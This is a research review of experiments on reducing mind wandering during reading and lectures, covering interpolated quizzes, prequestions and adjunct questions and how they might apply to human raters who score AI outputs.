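# Embedded questions, quizzes, reading aloud and incentives as remedies for mindless reading

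## Mindless reading and how remedies are tested

Raters are paid to read and score the outputs of AI systems. A rater can reach the end of a long answer and score it without being able to say what the middle contained, because they were thinking about something else while their eyes moved over some of the lines. Psychologists call this mindless reading. It matters here because AI companies use raters' scores to evaluate and train models. Most of the research has studied students and paid volunteers with textbooks, stories and recorded lectures, but several remedies that researchers have tried on those readers could in principle be added to a rater's screen.

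Mind wandering, which some papers call task-unrelated thought, means thinking about something unrelated to the task. Mindless reading is mind wandering while the eyes continue to move over the text. D'Mello and Mills (2021), in *Mind wandering during reading*, do not count inferences and elaborations that go beyond the text, since these help comprehension. A rater who stops at a claim about tax law and wonders whether it is true is therefore still on task. Skimming is a separate problem, because skimmers read fast on purpose. Klimovich, Rouet and Richter (2026), in *Mind wandering during first- and foreign-language reading*, excluded anyone who got through a text at more than 650 words per minute, which removed 11 of the 88 people they recruited on Clickworker and 5 of the 76 on Prolific, both paid online task sites.

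### How often it happens and what it costs

Most estimates put mind wandering during reading at about 30% of the time. D'Mello and Mills give 20–30%, Klimovich and colleagues about 30%, and Mézière, Hautala and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, 20–40%. A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of learning activities in general, *Task-unrelated thought during educational activities* (2022), also found about 30%. Rates in single experiments can be much lower. In *When there is noise on Sherlock Holmes*, people reading a story on a clean screen were off task 16% of the time.

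Part of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count. A reader wondering how many pages are left is thinking about the task but not about the text. *The Mind's Wanderlust*, a meta-analysis of 28 samples of learners, counted such thoughts separately and found that they occurred 23% of the time, compared with 29% for thoughts unrelated to the task. Only the unrelated thoughts were associated with poorer learning.

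The rate of mind-wandering also rises the longer people spend on a task. *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025), by Anthony Zanesco, Ekaterina Denkova and Amishi Jha, pooled almost half a million reports from more than 10,000 people. According to Medical Xpress' *Our minds drift more as tasks drag on, researchers find* (2024), people near the end of a task were typically off task at least half the time. But many of those people were doing laboratory tasks much more monotonous than reading. In the seven reading samples, people were off task roughly 11% to 25% of the time at first, and the rate rose in six of the samples. In one sample with a middling rise, it went from about 25% to about 37% in twenty minutes.

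Readers whose minds wander more tend to understand less, but the link is modest. Recent papers such as *Demotivated, but still attentive* cite a pooled correlation of −0.21 between mind wandering and reading comprehension, based on 73 correlations from 25 articles. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.) At −0.21, differences in mind wandering are associated with about 4% of the variation in comprehension scores. D'Mello and Mills had earlier found −0.31, but more than half of the results they combined came from their own group. The 2022 meta-analysis found −0.27 for learning activities in general.

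The usual explanation for the link is that a reader whose attention has wandered processes words less fully, then fails to follow the sentences, and ends up with a thin or wrong picture of what the text describes. D'Mello and Mills give the example of a story in which the villain wears a hood. Readers whose minds were wandering when that detail appeared were less likely to infer later that a hooded man was the villain. Poor comprehension probably also causes mind wandering, since people tend to stop paying attention to a text they cannot make sense of. But some experiments suggest that mind wandering itself impairs comprehension. When researchers got people to think about their own short-term plans before reading, their minds wandered more, and the increase statistically accounted for poorer comprehension.

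If the whole correlation were causal, which is a generous assumption, a remedy that cut mind wandering by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average) would raise comprehension by about a tenth of a standard deviation (0.5 × 0.21). The true link may be somewhat stronger, because each person's rate of mind wandering is estimated from only a handful of reports per text, and imprecise measures pull correlations towards zero. Even so, if a quiz raises test scores by half a standard deviation, most of that gain probably comes from something other than steadier attention.

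### The remedies

An interpolated test is a short quiz between two segments of a lecture or text, covering the segment just finished. It is appealing partly because of the forward testing effect, in which a test on earlier material improves learning of new material. Adjunct questions are placed within the text, either before the passage that answers them (prequestions) or after it (postquestions). Reading aloud makes the reader pronounce every word. Incentives reward a good result with money or permission to leave early. Goal instructions tell people beforehand what to aim for as they read.

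People sometimes let their minds wander deliberately. Klimovich and colleagues asked about this in three of their four studies, and found that the balance between deliberate and accidental mind wandering depended on how well readers could cope with the language. Paying a bored rater could plausibly discourage deliberate mind wandering, but it is less obvious how it would stop a lapse that the rater didn't choose and hasn't noticed.

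Single positive results in this field also deserve some suspicion. D'Mello and Mills describe a 2017 experiment in which people's minds wandered less when the text was in grey Comic Sans, presumably because the awkward typeface took more effort to read. However, *Demotivated, but still attentive* found that hard-to-read type lowered motivation but had no effect on mind wandering or comprehension.

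### Three outcomes

Researchers mostly measure mind wandering with thought probes, in which they interrupt people to ask what they were thinking about just before. Klimovich and colleagues showed participants a text of about 1,000 words one sentence at a time and interrupted them four times, on average every 215 words, to ask whether they had been reading the last sentence or thinking about something else. The alternative is self-catching, in which people press a key whenever they notice that their mind has wandered. This avoids interruptions but misses every lapse the reader doesn't notice. An increase in self-catching is also hard to interpret, because the reader may be lapsing more or just noticing more lapses.

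Both methods rely on self-reports. D'Mello and Mills report that people admit to more mind wandering when they are asked about being off the text than when they are asked about being on it, so rates from studies with different wording are hard to compare. Shelat and Schooler, in *The Costs and Benefits of Mind-Wandering*, a 2026 review, add that people who care more about making a good impression report less mind wandering. That would be a problem with raters, who have a reason to tell an employer that they were reading.

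Memory and comprehension tests are harder to fake. Readers take them minutes or days after reading, and may have to recall single facts or draw conclusions from several parts of the text. In studies of inserted questions, researchers separate questioned material, which the questions cover, from unquestioned material, which they don't. For raters, though, memory is only a proxy for having taken in an answer before scoring it, since they don't need to remember it the next day.

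Error detection, which means noticing a mistake or contradiction in the text rather than one's own lapse, comes closest to the rater's job. In *Your mind wanders weakly, your mind wanders deeply* (Schad, Nuthmann and Engbert, 2012), thirty German high-school students read fifty stories from elementary-school textbooks, about 17,500 words in total, and pressed the space bar whenever they noticed an error. The researchers had planted one roughly every 350 words. The students missed 39% of the errors in the first half of the session and 44% in the second. They missed more of the errors that required following the meaning, such as swapped nouns in a sentence, than of those that showed in a single word, such as an invented word.

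It is uncertain how well those percentages apply to raters. Schad and colleagues had advertised the session as relaxed reading and put the students in a reclining chair with a footstool, which presumably made them less attentive. On the other hand, the students knew that errors were coming and had seen examples. The stories were also very easy, so a miss was more likely to reflect inattention than ignorance, whereas a rater reading a difficult technical answer can miss an error while paying full attention. Raw detection rates also overstate the performance of people who press the key at everything, so researchers correct them with measures from signal detection theory. Employers run a rough version of the same test when they hide known-answer items, whose correct answers they already have, in a rating job.

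A remedy can change one of these outcomes without changing the others. For example, suppose a rater is reading a long answer about a medicine. The second paragraph gives the maximum daily dose, the sixth warns against combining the medicine with aspirin, and the ninth recommends taking the two together. After the second paragraph, the interface shows a question about the maximum dose. The rater recalls the dose or looks back for it, and will probably still know it the next day, so a memory test on the dose would show a gain. But by the sixth paragraph, the rater's mind may wander as often as it would have without the question. A thought probe there would then show no change, and the rater would miss the contradiction in the ninth paragraph.

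In real data too, mind wandering can change without a change in performance. Shelat and Schooler describe a 2025 experiment in which people watched an online lecture alongside recorded classmates who looked either attentive or bored. Bored classmates increased mind wandering but did not lower scores on the test afterwards, which the experimenters blamed on the test. *In pursuit of off-task thought* reports on people who read single words aloud or named colours. How often their minds wandered depended on how demanding the task was, but they did not perform worse when it happened. People can evidently think about other things while pronouncing a word. So a fall in mind wandering does not by itself show that raters will catch more errors, nor does better recall show that they were paying closer attention.

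### Comparison groups and effect sizes

Suppose readers who take a quiz between segments later remember more than readers who do not. The quiz group has spent longer on the material, met the key facts a second time, had a break from reading, and had to produce answers from memory. Any of these might explain the difference, and which ones a study can rule out depends on what the other group did while the first group took the quiz.

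If the other group just carried on reading (no activity), all four explanations remain open. Giving it an unrelated task of the same length, such as arithmetic, controls for the break. A restudy control is stricter because the group sees the quiz content and answers for the same time but doesn't have to answer any questions. If the quiz group still does better, having to answer is the likely reason.

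The choice of control condition makes a large difference to the results. Weinstein, in *New Meta-analysis of 217 Retrieval Practice Studies*, reports that practice tests consistently beat restudy, and that their advantage was much bigger against no activity or an unrelated task. Much of a big effect in a study without a restudy control may therefore come from repetition. That need not matter to an employer who only wants to know whether raters do better with quizzes than with the present interface. It matters a lot if the alternative is to show raters a short summary of the key points, which takes them less effort because they have no questions to answer.

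Studies use different tests with different numbers of questions, so researchers convert their results to a common scale. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages, in standard deviations:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

*When there is noise on Sherlock Holmes*, for example, compared a group that read a story on a clean screen with a group that read it through visual noise. The clean-screen group answered an average of 9.98 of 12 factual questions correctly, and the noise group 8.65. The standard deviation, combined across the two groups, was about 2.2, so d is 1.33 / 2.2, or roughly 0.6. If scores follow a bell curve, the average clean-screen reader did better than about 73% of the noise group. The groups' mind-wandering rates were 16% and 22%, but d for this difference is only about 0.3 because people varied so much in how often they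 drifted.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but these labels mean little unless the reader knows what the comparison group did. Some papers report Hedges' g, which is d corrected for small samples and can be read in the same way. Neither measure includes the time a remedy takes, so two remedies with a d of 0.5 look equally good even if one adds ten seconds to each answer and the other adds five minutes.

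## Lecture experiments with quizzes between segments

Most of the evidence that quizzes reduce mind wandering comes from recorded lectures. Experimenters can stop a recording at the same points for everyone and give each group a different activity during the pause, so they can easily include a control group that restudies the material. Early experiments found very large benefits for attention. Later ones found much smaller ones, though the gains in learning have held up somewhat better.

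### Early results

Szpunar, Khan and Schacter (2013), in *Interpolated memory tests reduce mind wandering and improve learning of online lectures*, showed Harvard undergraduates a 21-minute introduction to statistics in four segments. After each segment, everyone did arithmetic for a minute. The quiz group then spent two minutes on six questions about the segment just finished, such as how a population relates to a sample, while other students did more arithmetic. The experimenters told all the students that a computer would decide at random whether a quiz came next and that a test on the whole lecture would follow at the end, but the quiz schedule was fixed in advance. Every group took the quiz after the last segment, so the experimenters could fairly compare how well the groups had learned the same new material.

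In the first experiment, with 16 students per group, students rated their mind wandering after the lecture on a seven-point scale. The median was 4 with quizzes and 5 without. The second experiment, with 48 students, improved on the first by adding a restudy group and thought probes. The restudy group saw the six questions with their answers for the same two minutes. For the probes, an experimenter in the room asked "Are you mind wandering?" once per segment, and students marked yes or no on a sheet while the lecture continued. Students who took quizzes answered yes to 19% of the probes, compared with 39% in the restudy group and 41% in the arithmetic group. They got 89% of the questions on the last segment right, compared with 65% and 70%.

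The restudy group did no better than the arithmetic group on any measure, so seeing the key facts a second time does not explain the result. The quizzes did not seem to tire students either. The quiz group was less anxious about the final test and found the lecture less mentally taxing (a median of 2 out of 7, against 4 in the restudy group).

However, the attention result rests on very little data. Each student answered only four probes, so the gap between 19% and 39% amounts to less than one probe per student. One of the four came during the first segment, before anyone had taken a quiz.

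### Thoughts about the lecture and thoughts about other things

Three years later, *Interpolated Testing Influences Focused Attention and Improves Integration of Information*, by Jing, Szpunar and Schacter, reported an experiment with a 40-minute public-health lecture split into eight segments and 18 students per group. In each pause, the quiz group spent two and a half minutes writing down everything they could remember from the segment, while the restudy group spent the same time looking over the slides and their own notes. This time the quizzes made almost no difference to mind wandering, which students reported on 21% of the probes with quizzes and 24% with restudy (d = 0.15). But the quiz group recalled nearly twice as much from the last segment.

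Jing and colleagues suspected that their question was too broad. They had told students to answer yes if they were thinking about anything other than what the lecturer was discussing at that moment, which would include an earlier part of the lecture. In their second experiment, they gave another 36 students five choices: what the professor was saying, an earlier part of the lecture, a connection with the student's own life, something unrelated, or zoning out.

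The quiz and restudy groups again had about the same overall share of thoughts away from the lecturer's current words, at 23% and 25%. The quiz group reported unrelated thoughts or zoning out at only 3% of probes, compared with 15% in the restudy group (d = 0.90), but reported more thoughts connected with the lecture, at 20% compared with 10%. With 18 students per group answering eight probes each, the percentages for unrelated thoughts work out to 4 and 21 out of 144 probes, and a few easily distracted students could shift numbers that small.

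The kind of lecture plausibly matters here. Public health is easy to relate to one's own life, and each part of that lecture built on earlier parts. When Jing and colleagues ran a pilot with the statistics lecture from 2013, about 80% of the thoughts that strayed from the lecture were unrelated to it. A yes-or-no probe would therefore have worked reasonably well in the original experiment.

For raters, the increase in lecture-related thoughts might be more useful than the fall in unrelated ones. A rater can notice that the ninth paragraph of an answer contradicts the sixth only if the sixth comes to mind. Jing and colleagues also showed students individual slides after the lecture and asked them to relate each one to the rest of it. In the second experiment, the quiz group mentioned an average of 8.4 facts from other slides, compared with 3.0 for the restudy group. But the researchers didn't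 plant contradictions in the lecture, so it is unknown whether the quiz group would have caught more of them.

### Questions before each segment

Pan, Schmitt and colleagues (2020), in *Pretesting Reduces Mind Wandering and Enhances Learning During Online Lectures*, asked questions before the material. Their students watched a 26-minute lecture on signal detection theory in four parts. Before each part, they spent four minutes either guessing the answers to four multiple-choice questions about it or solving algebra problems. The researchers did not allow notes. After each part, students rated their attention during it from 0 to 100.

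Among 105 students in the laboratory, the average rating was 67 with pretests and 59 with algebra (d = 0.39). In a second experiment, with 143 students working online, the average was 50 with algebra, compared with 67 with a pretest before each part (d = 0.74) and 71 with all the pretests at the start (d = 0.91).

These ratings are weaker evidence than answers to probes because students had to sum up five minutes of attention from memory, and someone who has just recognised the answer to a pretest question may feel more attentive than they were. It is also unclear how much of the difference between the groups came from the pretests and how much from the tedium of sixteen minutes of algebra. Attention ratings declined over the lecture about as steeply with pretests as without them. In the laboratory, they fell from 73 to 59 in the pretest group and from 67 to 52 in the algebra group.

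The gains in learning were also uneven. In the laboratory, students who took pretests got 83% of the pretested questions right, compared with 72% in the algebra group, but scores on new questions were close, at 75% and 72%. Online, pretests helped with new questions as well. Experiments with prequestions in text also raise the issue of whether readers learn only what the questions cover.

### A larger experiment without notes

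Welhaf, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolated testing and content pretesting as interventions to reduce task-unrelated thoughts*, tested both remedies on a much larger sample. They analysed data from 195 undergraduates at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, none of whom had taken a statistics course. The students watched 52 minutes of narrated slides on basic statistics, in five blocks, without taking notes. After each block they spent two minutes on six questions. Half the students had to answer the questions, and the other half saw them with the correct answers highlighted. At fifteen probes during the lecture, students chose among seven descriptions of what they had just been thinking. Two of these, thoughts about the lecture topic and thoughts about how well they were understanding it, did not count as mind wandering, even though they were not about what the lecture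 was covering at that moment.

Students' minds wandered at 40% of the probes with quizzes and 47% with restudy (d = 0.29). If you picked one student at random from each group, the restudying student would have mind-wandered more often about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if quizzes made no difference. The result was only just statistically significant, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large slightly less than 5% of the time.

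Welhaf and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which here measures how many times as likely the data were if quizzes had an effect as if they had none. It was 0.99, so the data favoured neither hypothesis. Leaving out the first block, when nobody had yet taken a quiz, widened the gap slightly to 42% against 51%, but raised the Bayes factor only to 1.78.

The quizzes did not increase lecture-related thoughts (about 15% in both groups) or improve scores on the final test (d = −0.07). The restudy group happened to score slightly better on a pretest, but adjusting for that did not change the conclusions.

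The design of the quizzes and final test may partly explain the lack of a learning gain. Students had to calculate a standard deviation in part of the final test, the test questions differed from those in the quizzes, and students never found out whether their quiz answers were right. Welhaf and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which some of these features were associated with smaller benefits from testing. The expected gain from better attention was also small. Mind wandering correlated at −0.39 with test scores. Even if that link were entirely causal, a fall of 0.29 standard deviations in mind wandering would raise scores by only about 0.11 standard deviations (0.29 × 0.39), too little for an experiment with 195 people to detect reliably.

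About half the students had taken a pretest on the topics of the lecture, and the rest had taken one on statistics topics that the lecture didn't cover. The two groups had almost the same rate of mind wandering, 43% and 44%. Apparently, knowing the topics in advance did not help students pay attention. But this does not contradict the results of Pan and colleagues, because everyone had taken a difficult pretest. If pretests work by showing people how little they know, a pretest on other statistics topics might work just as well.

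### Why the estimates shrank

Small samples probably explain much of the fall. With 16 people per group, a difference is only statistically significant if d is at least about 0.72. If the true effect were 0.3, an experiment of that size would find a significant benefit about one time in eight, and the estimate would then be more than twice the true effect. Jing and colleagues chose their sample size by assuming that d was 1.05, the figure in the 2013 paper, so their experiments were also too small to detect a modest effect.

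The probes also differed. In 2013 an experimenter asked students a yes-or-no question about whether their minds were wandering. Welhaf and colleagues had students choose from a list on a screen and gave them nearly four times as many probes, which gives a more stable estimate of how often each student's mind wandered. It is unclear which way the older method would have biased the comparison. Students who had just done well on a quiz may have been more reluctant to admit mind wandering in front of the experimenter, but there is no direct evidence of this.

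Note-taking could also have inflated the early results. In the second 2013 experiment, students who took quizzes added notes to 24% of the slides, compared with 9% in the restudy group. An earlier experiment by some of Welhaf's co-authors found that encouraging students to take notes reduced mind wandering, at least among those who knew little about the topic. So the quizzes may have worked partly by getting students to take notes. If so, a rating interface with quizzes but nowhere to write notes would lose some of the benefit.

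But notes cannot be the whole explanation. In Jing and colleagues' second experiment, the quiz group annotated about as many slides as the restudy group (57% and 61%), yet had fewer unrelated thoughts and recalled much more. Counting annotated slides doesn't show how useful the notes were, however. Assadipour, Ahn and Chan (2025) provide better evidence in *Interpolated Retrieval of Relevant Material, Not Irrelevant Material, Enhances New Learning*. They banned notes and still found that quizzes improved learning of later material.

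Welhaf and colleagues suggest that another possible reason is that Harvard students resemble each other more than students at a large state university do. The same raw difference gives a larger d in a more uniform group because the standard deviation is smaller. This doesn't seem to explain the larger d in the 2013 experiment, though, because its published test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points in mind wandering, and Welhaf and colleagues found about 25. The raw difference itself shrank from 20 points to 7.

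Students in the larger experiment also took quizzes less often, roughly every ten minutes compared with about every five in the earlier work. More frequent quizzes might have kept attention steadier, but none of these experiments varied the spacing.

### An average of the four comparisons

Four of these experiments compared quizzes with restudy and measured mind wandering with probes during the lecture. The inverse-variance average below combines their results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It is the author's own calculation from the published figures.

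The 2013 result needs a correction first. Szpunar and colleagues give d as 1.05, but they also report a t statistic (the difference between the groups divided by its standard error) of 2.34. With 16 people per group, that implies a smaller effect:

d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = 2.34 × √(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 0.83

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The variance of each d, which measures its uncertainty, is approximately:

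v = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁ × n₂) + d² / (2 × (n₁ + n₂))

Each experiment's weight is 1/v. A positive d means less mind wandering with quizzes.

| Experiment | People (quiz, restudy) | d | Variance | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szpunar and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 16, 16 | 0.83 | 0.136 | 7.4 | 10% |
| Jing and colleagues, Experiment 1 | 18, 18 | 0.15 | 0.111 | 9.0 | 12% |
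| Jing and colleagues, Experiment 2, unrelated thoughts | 18, 18 | 0.90 | 0.122 | 8.2 | 11% |
| Welhaf and colleagues | 99, 96 | 0.29 | 0.021 | 48.2 | 66% |

The weighted average of the d values is 0.40. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.17 to 0.63. If the standard deviation were 25 percentage points, a d of 0.40 would mean that mind wandering fell by about 10 points, for example from 45% of the time to 35%.

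The average depends on how one counts thoughts in Jing and colleagues' second experiment. Counting every thought away from the lecturer's current words, as their first experiment did, reduces the second experiment's d from 0.90 to 0.11 and the average to 0.31. Using the printed 1.05 for the 2013 experiment barely changes the average, which becomes 0.42. Allowing the true effect to differ between experiments gives small studies more influence and raises the average to 0.46.

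All of these figures are probably somewhat too high, because small experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published. An effect of 0.3, close to the result of the largest experiment, seems a reasonable guess for lectures.

### Newer studies of attention

Ebbert, Claassen and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing mind wandering in video-based learning*, divided 138 people into three groups. One only watched a video, one answered quiz questions at pauses, and one wrote explanations of the material in their own words. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned or how many lapses they reported. This experiment cannot go into the average because it relied on self-catching, which misses the lapses that people don't notice. People who reported more lapses learned more, presumably because those who monitor their attention both catch more lapses and recover sooner.

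In *A mind-wandering account of the testing effect*, Wong and Lim (2022) also used a recorded lecture and found a more favourable result. Recalling the material kept learners' attention steady over time, whether or not their study method changed. When they did not have to recall it, mind wandering surged when they repeated a study method.

Restudy may be a poor comparison because it bores people. *Online Studying and Restudying Text Versus Video* (MacLeod, Bianchi and MacLeod) describes two earlier studies in which people's minds wandered more when they reread a text or rewatched a video. If restudy makes attention worse, part of the apparent benefit of quizzes is the harm done by restudy. In the 2013 experiment, however, students who restudied were no more distracted than those who did arithmetic. The probes also came during new segments of the lecture, when nobody was restudying.

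### The time quizzes take

By a rough comparison, the quizzes in the lecture experiments took more time than they recovered in attentive watching. In Welhaf and colleagues' experiment, mind wandering fell by 7 percentage points over 52 minutes, which is equivalent to about three and a half more minutes of attentive watching, but the quizzes took ten minutes. In the 2013 experiment, a fall of 20 points over 21 minutes recovered about four minutes, and the quizzes took eight. In Jing and colleagues' second experiment, the quizzes took twenty minutes and recovered less than five.

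These sums assume that quizzes would reduce mind wandering by the same amount compared with uninterrupted watching, which none of the three papers tested. They also leave out any learning directly from the quizzes. But if an employer only wanted more minutes of attention per hour of paid work, quizzes on this scale would not be worth the time they take. A single ten-second question might be much more worthwhile if it had a similar effect, but these experiments tested only quizzes of two minutes or more.

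### Why a quiz might help with later material

The better scores on the last segment of a lecture are an example of the forward testing effect. *Enhancing learning and retrieval of new information* (Yang, Potts and Shanks, 2018) reviews similar results with word lists, names and faces, paintings and text. In one experiment, people studied five lists of words. Those who recalled each list before studying the next remembered about twice as many words from the fifth list as those who restudied or did maths instead. Raters don't need to remember an answer later, so a quiz partway through it is only worthwhile if it improves their reading of the rest or sends them back to something they missed.

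Yang and colleagues list eight explanations for the effect, several of which overlap. Welhaf and colleagues discuss another, the resource account, in which quizzes redirect attention from other thoughts to the lecture. Wong and Lim's result fits this account, as do experiments with word lists in which people's minds wandered less while they recalled a list than while they reread it. But Welhaf and colleagues point out that the account is incomplete, because it doesn't explain why a quiz should redirect attention better than restudy does.

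The improvement in attention also seems too small to account for the gains in learning. Combining their two experiments, Assadipour and colleagues found that quizzes improved learning of later material by about 0.5 standard deviations. If quizzes reduce mind wandering by 0.4 standard deviations and the link between mind wandering and test scores is −0.39, better attention would contribute only about 0.16 standard deviations. In Jing and colleagues' first experiment, the quiz group recalled far more of the last segment (d = 1.54) despite similar rates of mind wandering.

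Another possibility is that quizzes show people what they have missed. People who restudy slides they have just seen may think they know the material because it feels familiar, while people who fail to answer a question find out that they don't know it and try harder. This would also explain why relevant and irrelevant pretests had the same effect on attention in Welhaf and colleagues' experiment. It fits the 2013 results less well, since the quizzed students did well on the questions and ended up less anxious than the others.

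People may also pay attention because they expect another quiz. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which people estimated, before each word list, how likely they were to be tested on it. The estimates rose over time among people who kept getting tests and fell among those who didn't. In the lecture experiments, every group heard at the start that quizzes were possible, but the restudy groups were still less attentive than the quiz groups. An employer who tries to save time by warning raters about quizzes without giving any may therefore find that they pay less attention than if they were quizzed.

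The remaining explanations differ on what the quiz has to cover. According to the strategy-change account, people learn from a quiz what sort of thing to look out for, and study the next part accordingly. According to the context-change account, switching from taking in information to recalling it changes a person's state of mind, which makes memories from before and after the switch easier to keep apart. If this change were enough to improve learning, recalling anything at all should help.

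Assadipour and colleagues tested this with a 15-minute lecture on statistics or physics in three segments. After each of the first two, people spent three minutes doing one of four things:

- answering six questions about the segment
- reading slides with the same information
- describing their childhood home or a memorable holiday
- listing examples of categories such as furniture or vegetables

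Everyone then took a test on the third segment. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Activity between segments | Laboratory (249 people) | Online (246 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz on the lecture | 60% | 55% |
| Review slides | 44% | 46% |
| Personal memories | 52% | 45% |
| Listing examples | 47% | 41% |

Only the quizzes on the lecture beat the review slides by a statistically significant margin (d = 0.64 in the laboratory and 0.38 online). The online figure is probably the better guide to raters who work from home. Most participants in that experiment came from Prolific. The researchers suggest that people at home may have had more distractions, but the difference between the two experiments could have been due to chance. They did not use thought probes, so they did not measure mind wandering directly.

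The results count against context change as the main cause. However, people who wrote more about their home or holiday, or listed more examples, did better on the third segment, even after the researchers controlled for how seriously participants said they had taken the experiment. Assadipour and colleagues treat this as tentative support for context change, but acknowledge that people who are good with words might do better at both tasks.

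*When Retrieval Practice Promotes New Learning* proposes that strategy change matters most when the earlier and later material are related and context change matters most when they are not, which would reconcile the findings. The paragraphs of a long AI answer are usually about the same subject, so on this view an unrelated puzzle or memory task halfway through would not help a rater much.

Besides a change in strategy, better memory of the first two segments could also explain the result. The quizzes would have strengthened that memory, which may have made the third segment easier to understand. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment with a three-section text that supports this. People who recalled each section before going on remembered about twice as much of the third section as people who read only that section. Those who read only the third section had no earlier material to confuse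 it with, so the benefit must have come from something other than preventing such confusion.

In another experiment that Yang and colleagues describe, people studied facts about artists, with or without fill-in-the-blank tests, and then learned to recognise the styles of painters they had not seen before. Those who had taken the tests did better, even though both the material and the type of question had changed. Neither better understanding nor a better strategy easily explains this result, and Yang and colleagues think the tests made people try harder. Several of these processes probably operate together, and no lecture experiment so far has separated them.

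### Possible side effects for raters

If quizzes make people try harder, they may also slow them down. Yang and colleagues report that people who studied word lists at their own pace spent less time on each successive list unless they were tested after every one. Raters also set their own pace, so a quiz could lead them to read the rest of an answer more slowly. That might improve the ratings, but the quiz would then add more time than it takes to complete.

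Quizzes can also draw attention away from new material. In another experiment in the review, people first learned names for a set of faces. Some of them then had to recall each name just before seeing the face again with its name and a profession. They remembered more names than people who had only restudied the names, but fewer professions. One explanation is that the test kept them working on the name when they should have been learning the profession. When researchers showed the new information separately from the old, the harm disappeared. This suggests letting a rater finish with one question before showing the next paragraph, so that the old material doesn't compete with the new.

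A reading strategy learned from quizzes could cause a similar problem. If every question asks for a number or a name, raters may start to read for those and pay less attention to whether the argument makes sense.

It is also uncertain how far results from lectures apply to text. A lecture carries on when the listener's attention lapses, while a reader can stop and go back, so quizzes may help readers less. MacLeod and colleagues gave 385 students the same short lecture twice, as a video both times, as a transcript both times, or as one followed by the other. Those who read the transcript both times scored highest on the test, which the researchers attribute to reading requiring more attention and more active processing.

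## Text experiments with inserted questions

Readers can go back over a text, so they may need questions less than lecture audiences do, but they can also look up whatever a question shows they have missed. Studies of questions inserted into texts have mostly measured memory. They found that readers learn more of the material the questions cover, but little or nothing more of the rest.

### Rothkopf's experiment

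In 1966 the psychologist Ernst Rothkopf published an early experiment on adjunct questions. He suspected that repeatedly having to answer questions changes how people read a text, including the parts the questions don't cover. Psychologists call this the mathemagenic hypothesis, from Greek words for learning and giving birth.

The software designer Andy Matuschak describes Rothkopf's experiment in his notes on *Learning from Written Instructive Materials*. Some students answered questions before each passage and others after it, and only some were told the correct answers. A control group read the text without questions, as did another group that Rothkopf told to read slowly and carefully. Rothkopf then tested the students on the inserted questions and, separately, on other details from the text.

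Better scores on the other details would show a change in reading only if the inserted questions gave no clues to those details. Rothkopf checked this by having a separate group practise the inserted questions without reading the text. The practice did not improve their scores on the other details.

Students who answered questions after each passage, without learning the correct answers, remembered many more of the details the questions didn't cover than the control group did. Questions before the passages didn't have this benefit. But students told to read slowly and carefully gained about as much as those who answered questions afterwards. On the inserted questions, students who had answered them after each passage and then seen the correct answers scored about twice as high as the slow-and-careful group. Rothkopf concluded that questions after a passage improve reading in general and also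 teach the specific facts they cover.

Raters would need only the first of these benefits, and one sentence of instructions produced it just as well. This benefit may simply have come from spending longer on the text. The slow-and-careful group spent much longer reading than the students who saw the correct answers, and those who answered postquestions without seeing the answers also read more slowly.

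### Questioned and unquestioned material

Later experiments support the suspicion about reading time. Hamaker (1986), in *The Effects of Adjunct Questions on Prose Learning*, reviewed the research up to then and divided the test questions into three kinds: repeats of the inserted questions, questions on related material, and questions on unrelated material. Inserted questions improved scores greatly on the repeats and less on related material. Factual prequestions lowered scores on unrelated material. Factual postquestions raised those scores only when readers could take as long as they liked, and lowered them when researchers held study time constant.

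So factual questions seem to help with the rest of a text only if they get people to spend more time on it. An employer who pays raters by the hour would pay for that extra time. If the employer instead sets a time limit or pays a flat rate per answer, raters might become better at what the questions cover and worse at everything else.

The largest recent analysis, *Guessing as a learning intervention* (St. Hilaire, Chan and Ahn, 2023), covers only prequestions, which people get without answers before studying a text or video. It combined 76 published and unpublished sources. People given prequestions outscored those without by g = 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.66) on material the questions covered, but by only 0.04 (−0.04 to 0.11) on other material, where nearly half the studies found no benefit or a loss. Selective publication probably doesn't explain the gain on the covered material,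 since the effect was nearly as large in unpublished studies (0.49) as in published ones (0.59).

Hamaker found that factual prequestions impaired learning of unrelated material, whereas the newer average effect is close to zero. This may be partly because results on unquestioned material have become more favourable over the decades. Most video-lecture experiments are recent, and prequestions helped with unquestioned material in videos (g = 0.17) but not in texts. St. Hilaire and colleagues suggest that people reading a text can scan it for keywords from the questions, while people watching a video have to watch the rest too and learn some of it. A rater reading a long answer on a screen can also scan it for keywords.

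The table gives some of their other comparisons.

| Type of study | g, questioned material | g, unquestioned material |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Video or audio | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Researchers set the study time | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| People set their own pace | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| All questions at the start | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Questions before each part | 0.57 | −0.06 |
| People had to guess the answers | 0.65 | 0.06 |
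| People only read the questions | 0.22 | −0.07 |

These comparisons are between different studies, which may have differed in other ways too. Still, the conditions closest to a rater's job, text read at one's own pace, are among the less favourable ones. St. Hilaire and colleagues suggest that a fixed study time works as a minimum, keeping people on the material longer than they would have chosen. Among the studies with a fixed study time, prequestions also helped more with material they didn't cover when people had more time per word.

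### Attention

Researchers usually attribute the benefit of prequestions to attention, reasoning that readers who know what to look for will notice it when they reach it. But St. Hilaire and colleagues point out that experiments on prequestions generally do not measure attention. Apart from trials in which an eye tracker triggers a question when the reader seems to have drifted, the evidence on inserted questions in text comes from memory tests, which do not measure how much the questions reduce mind wandering.

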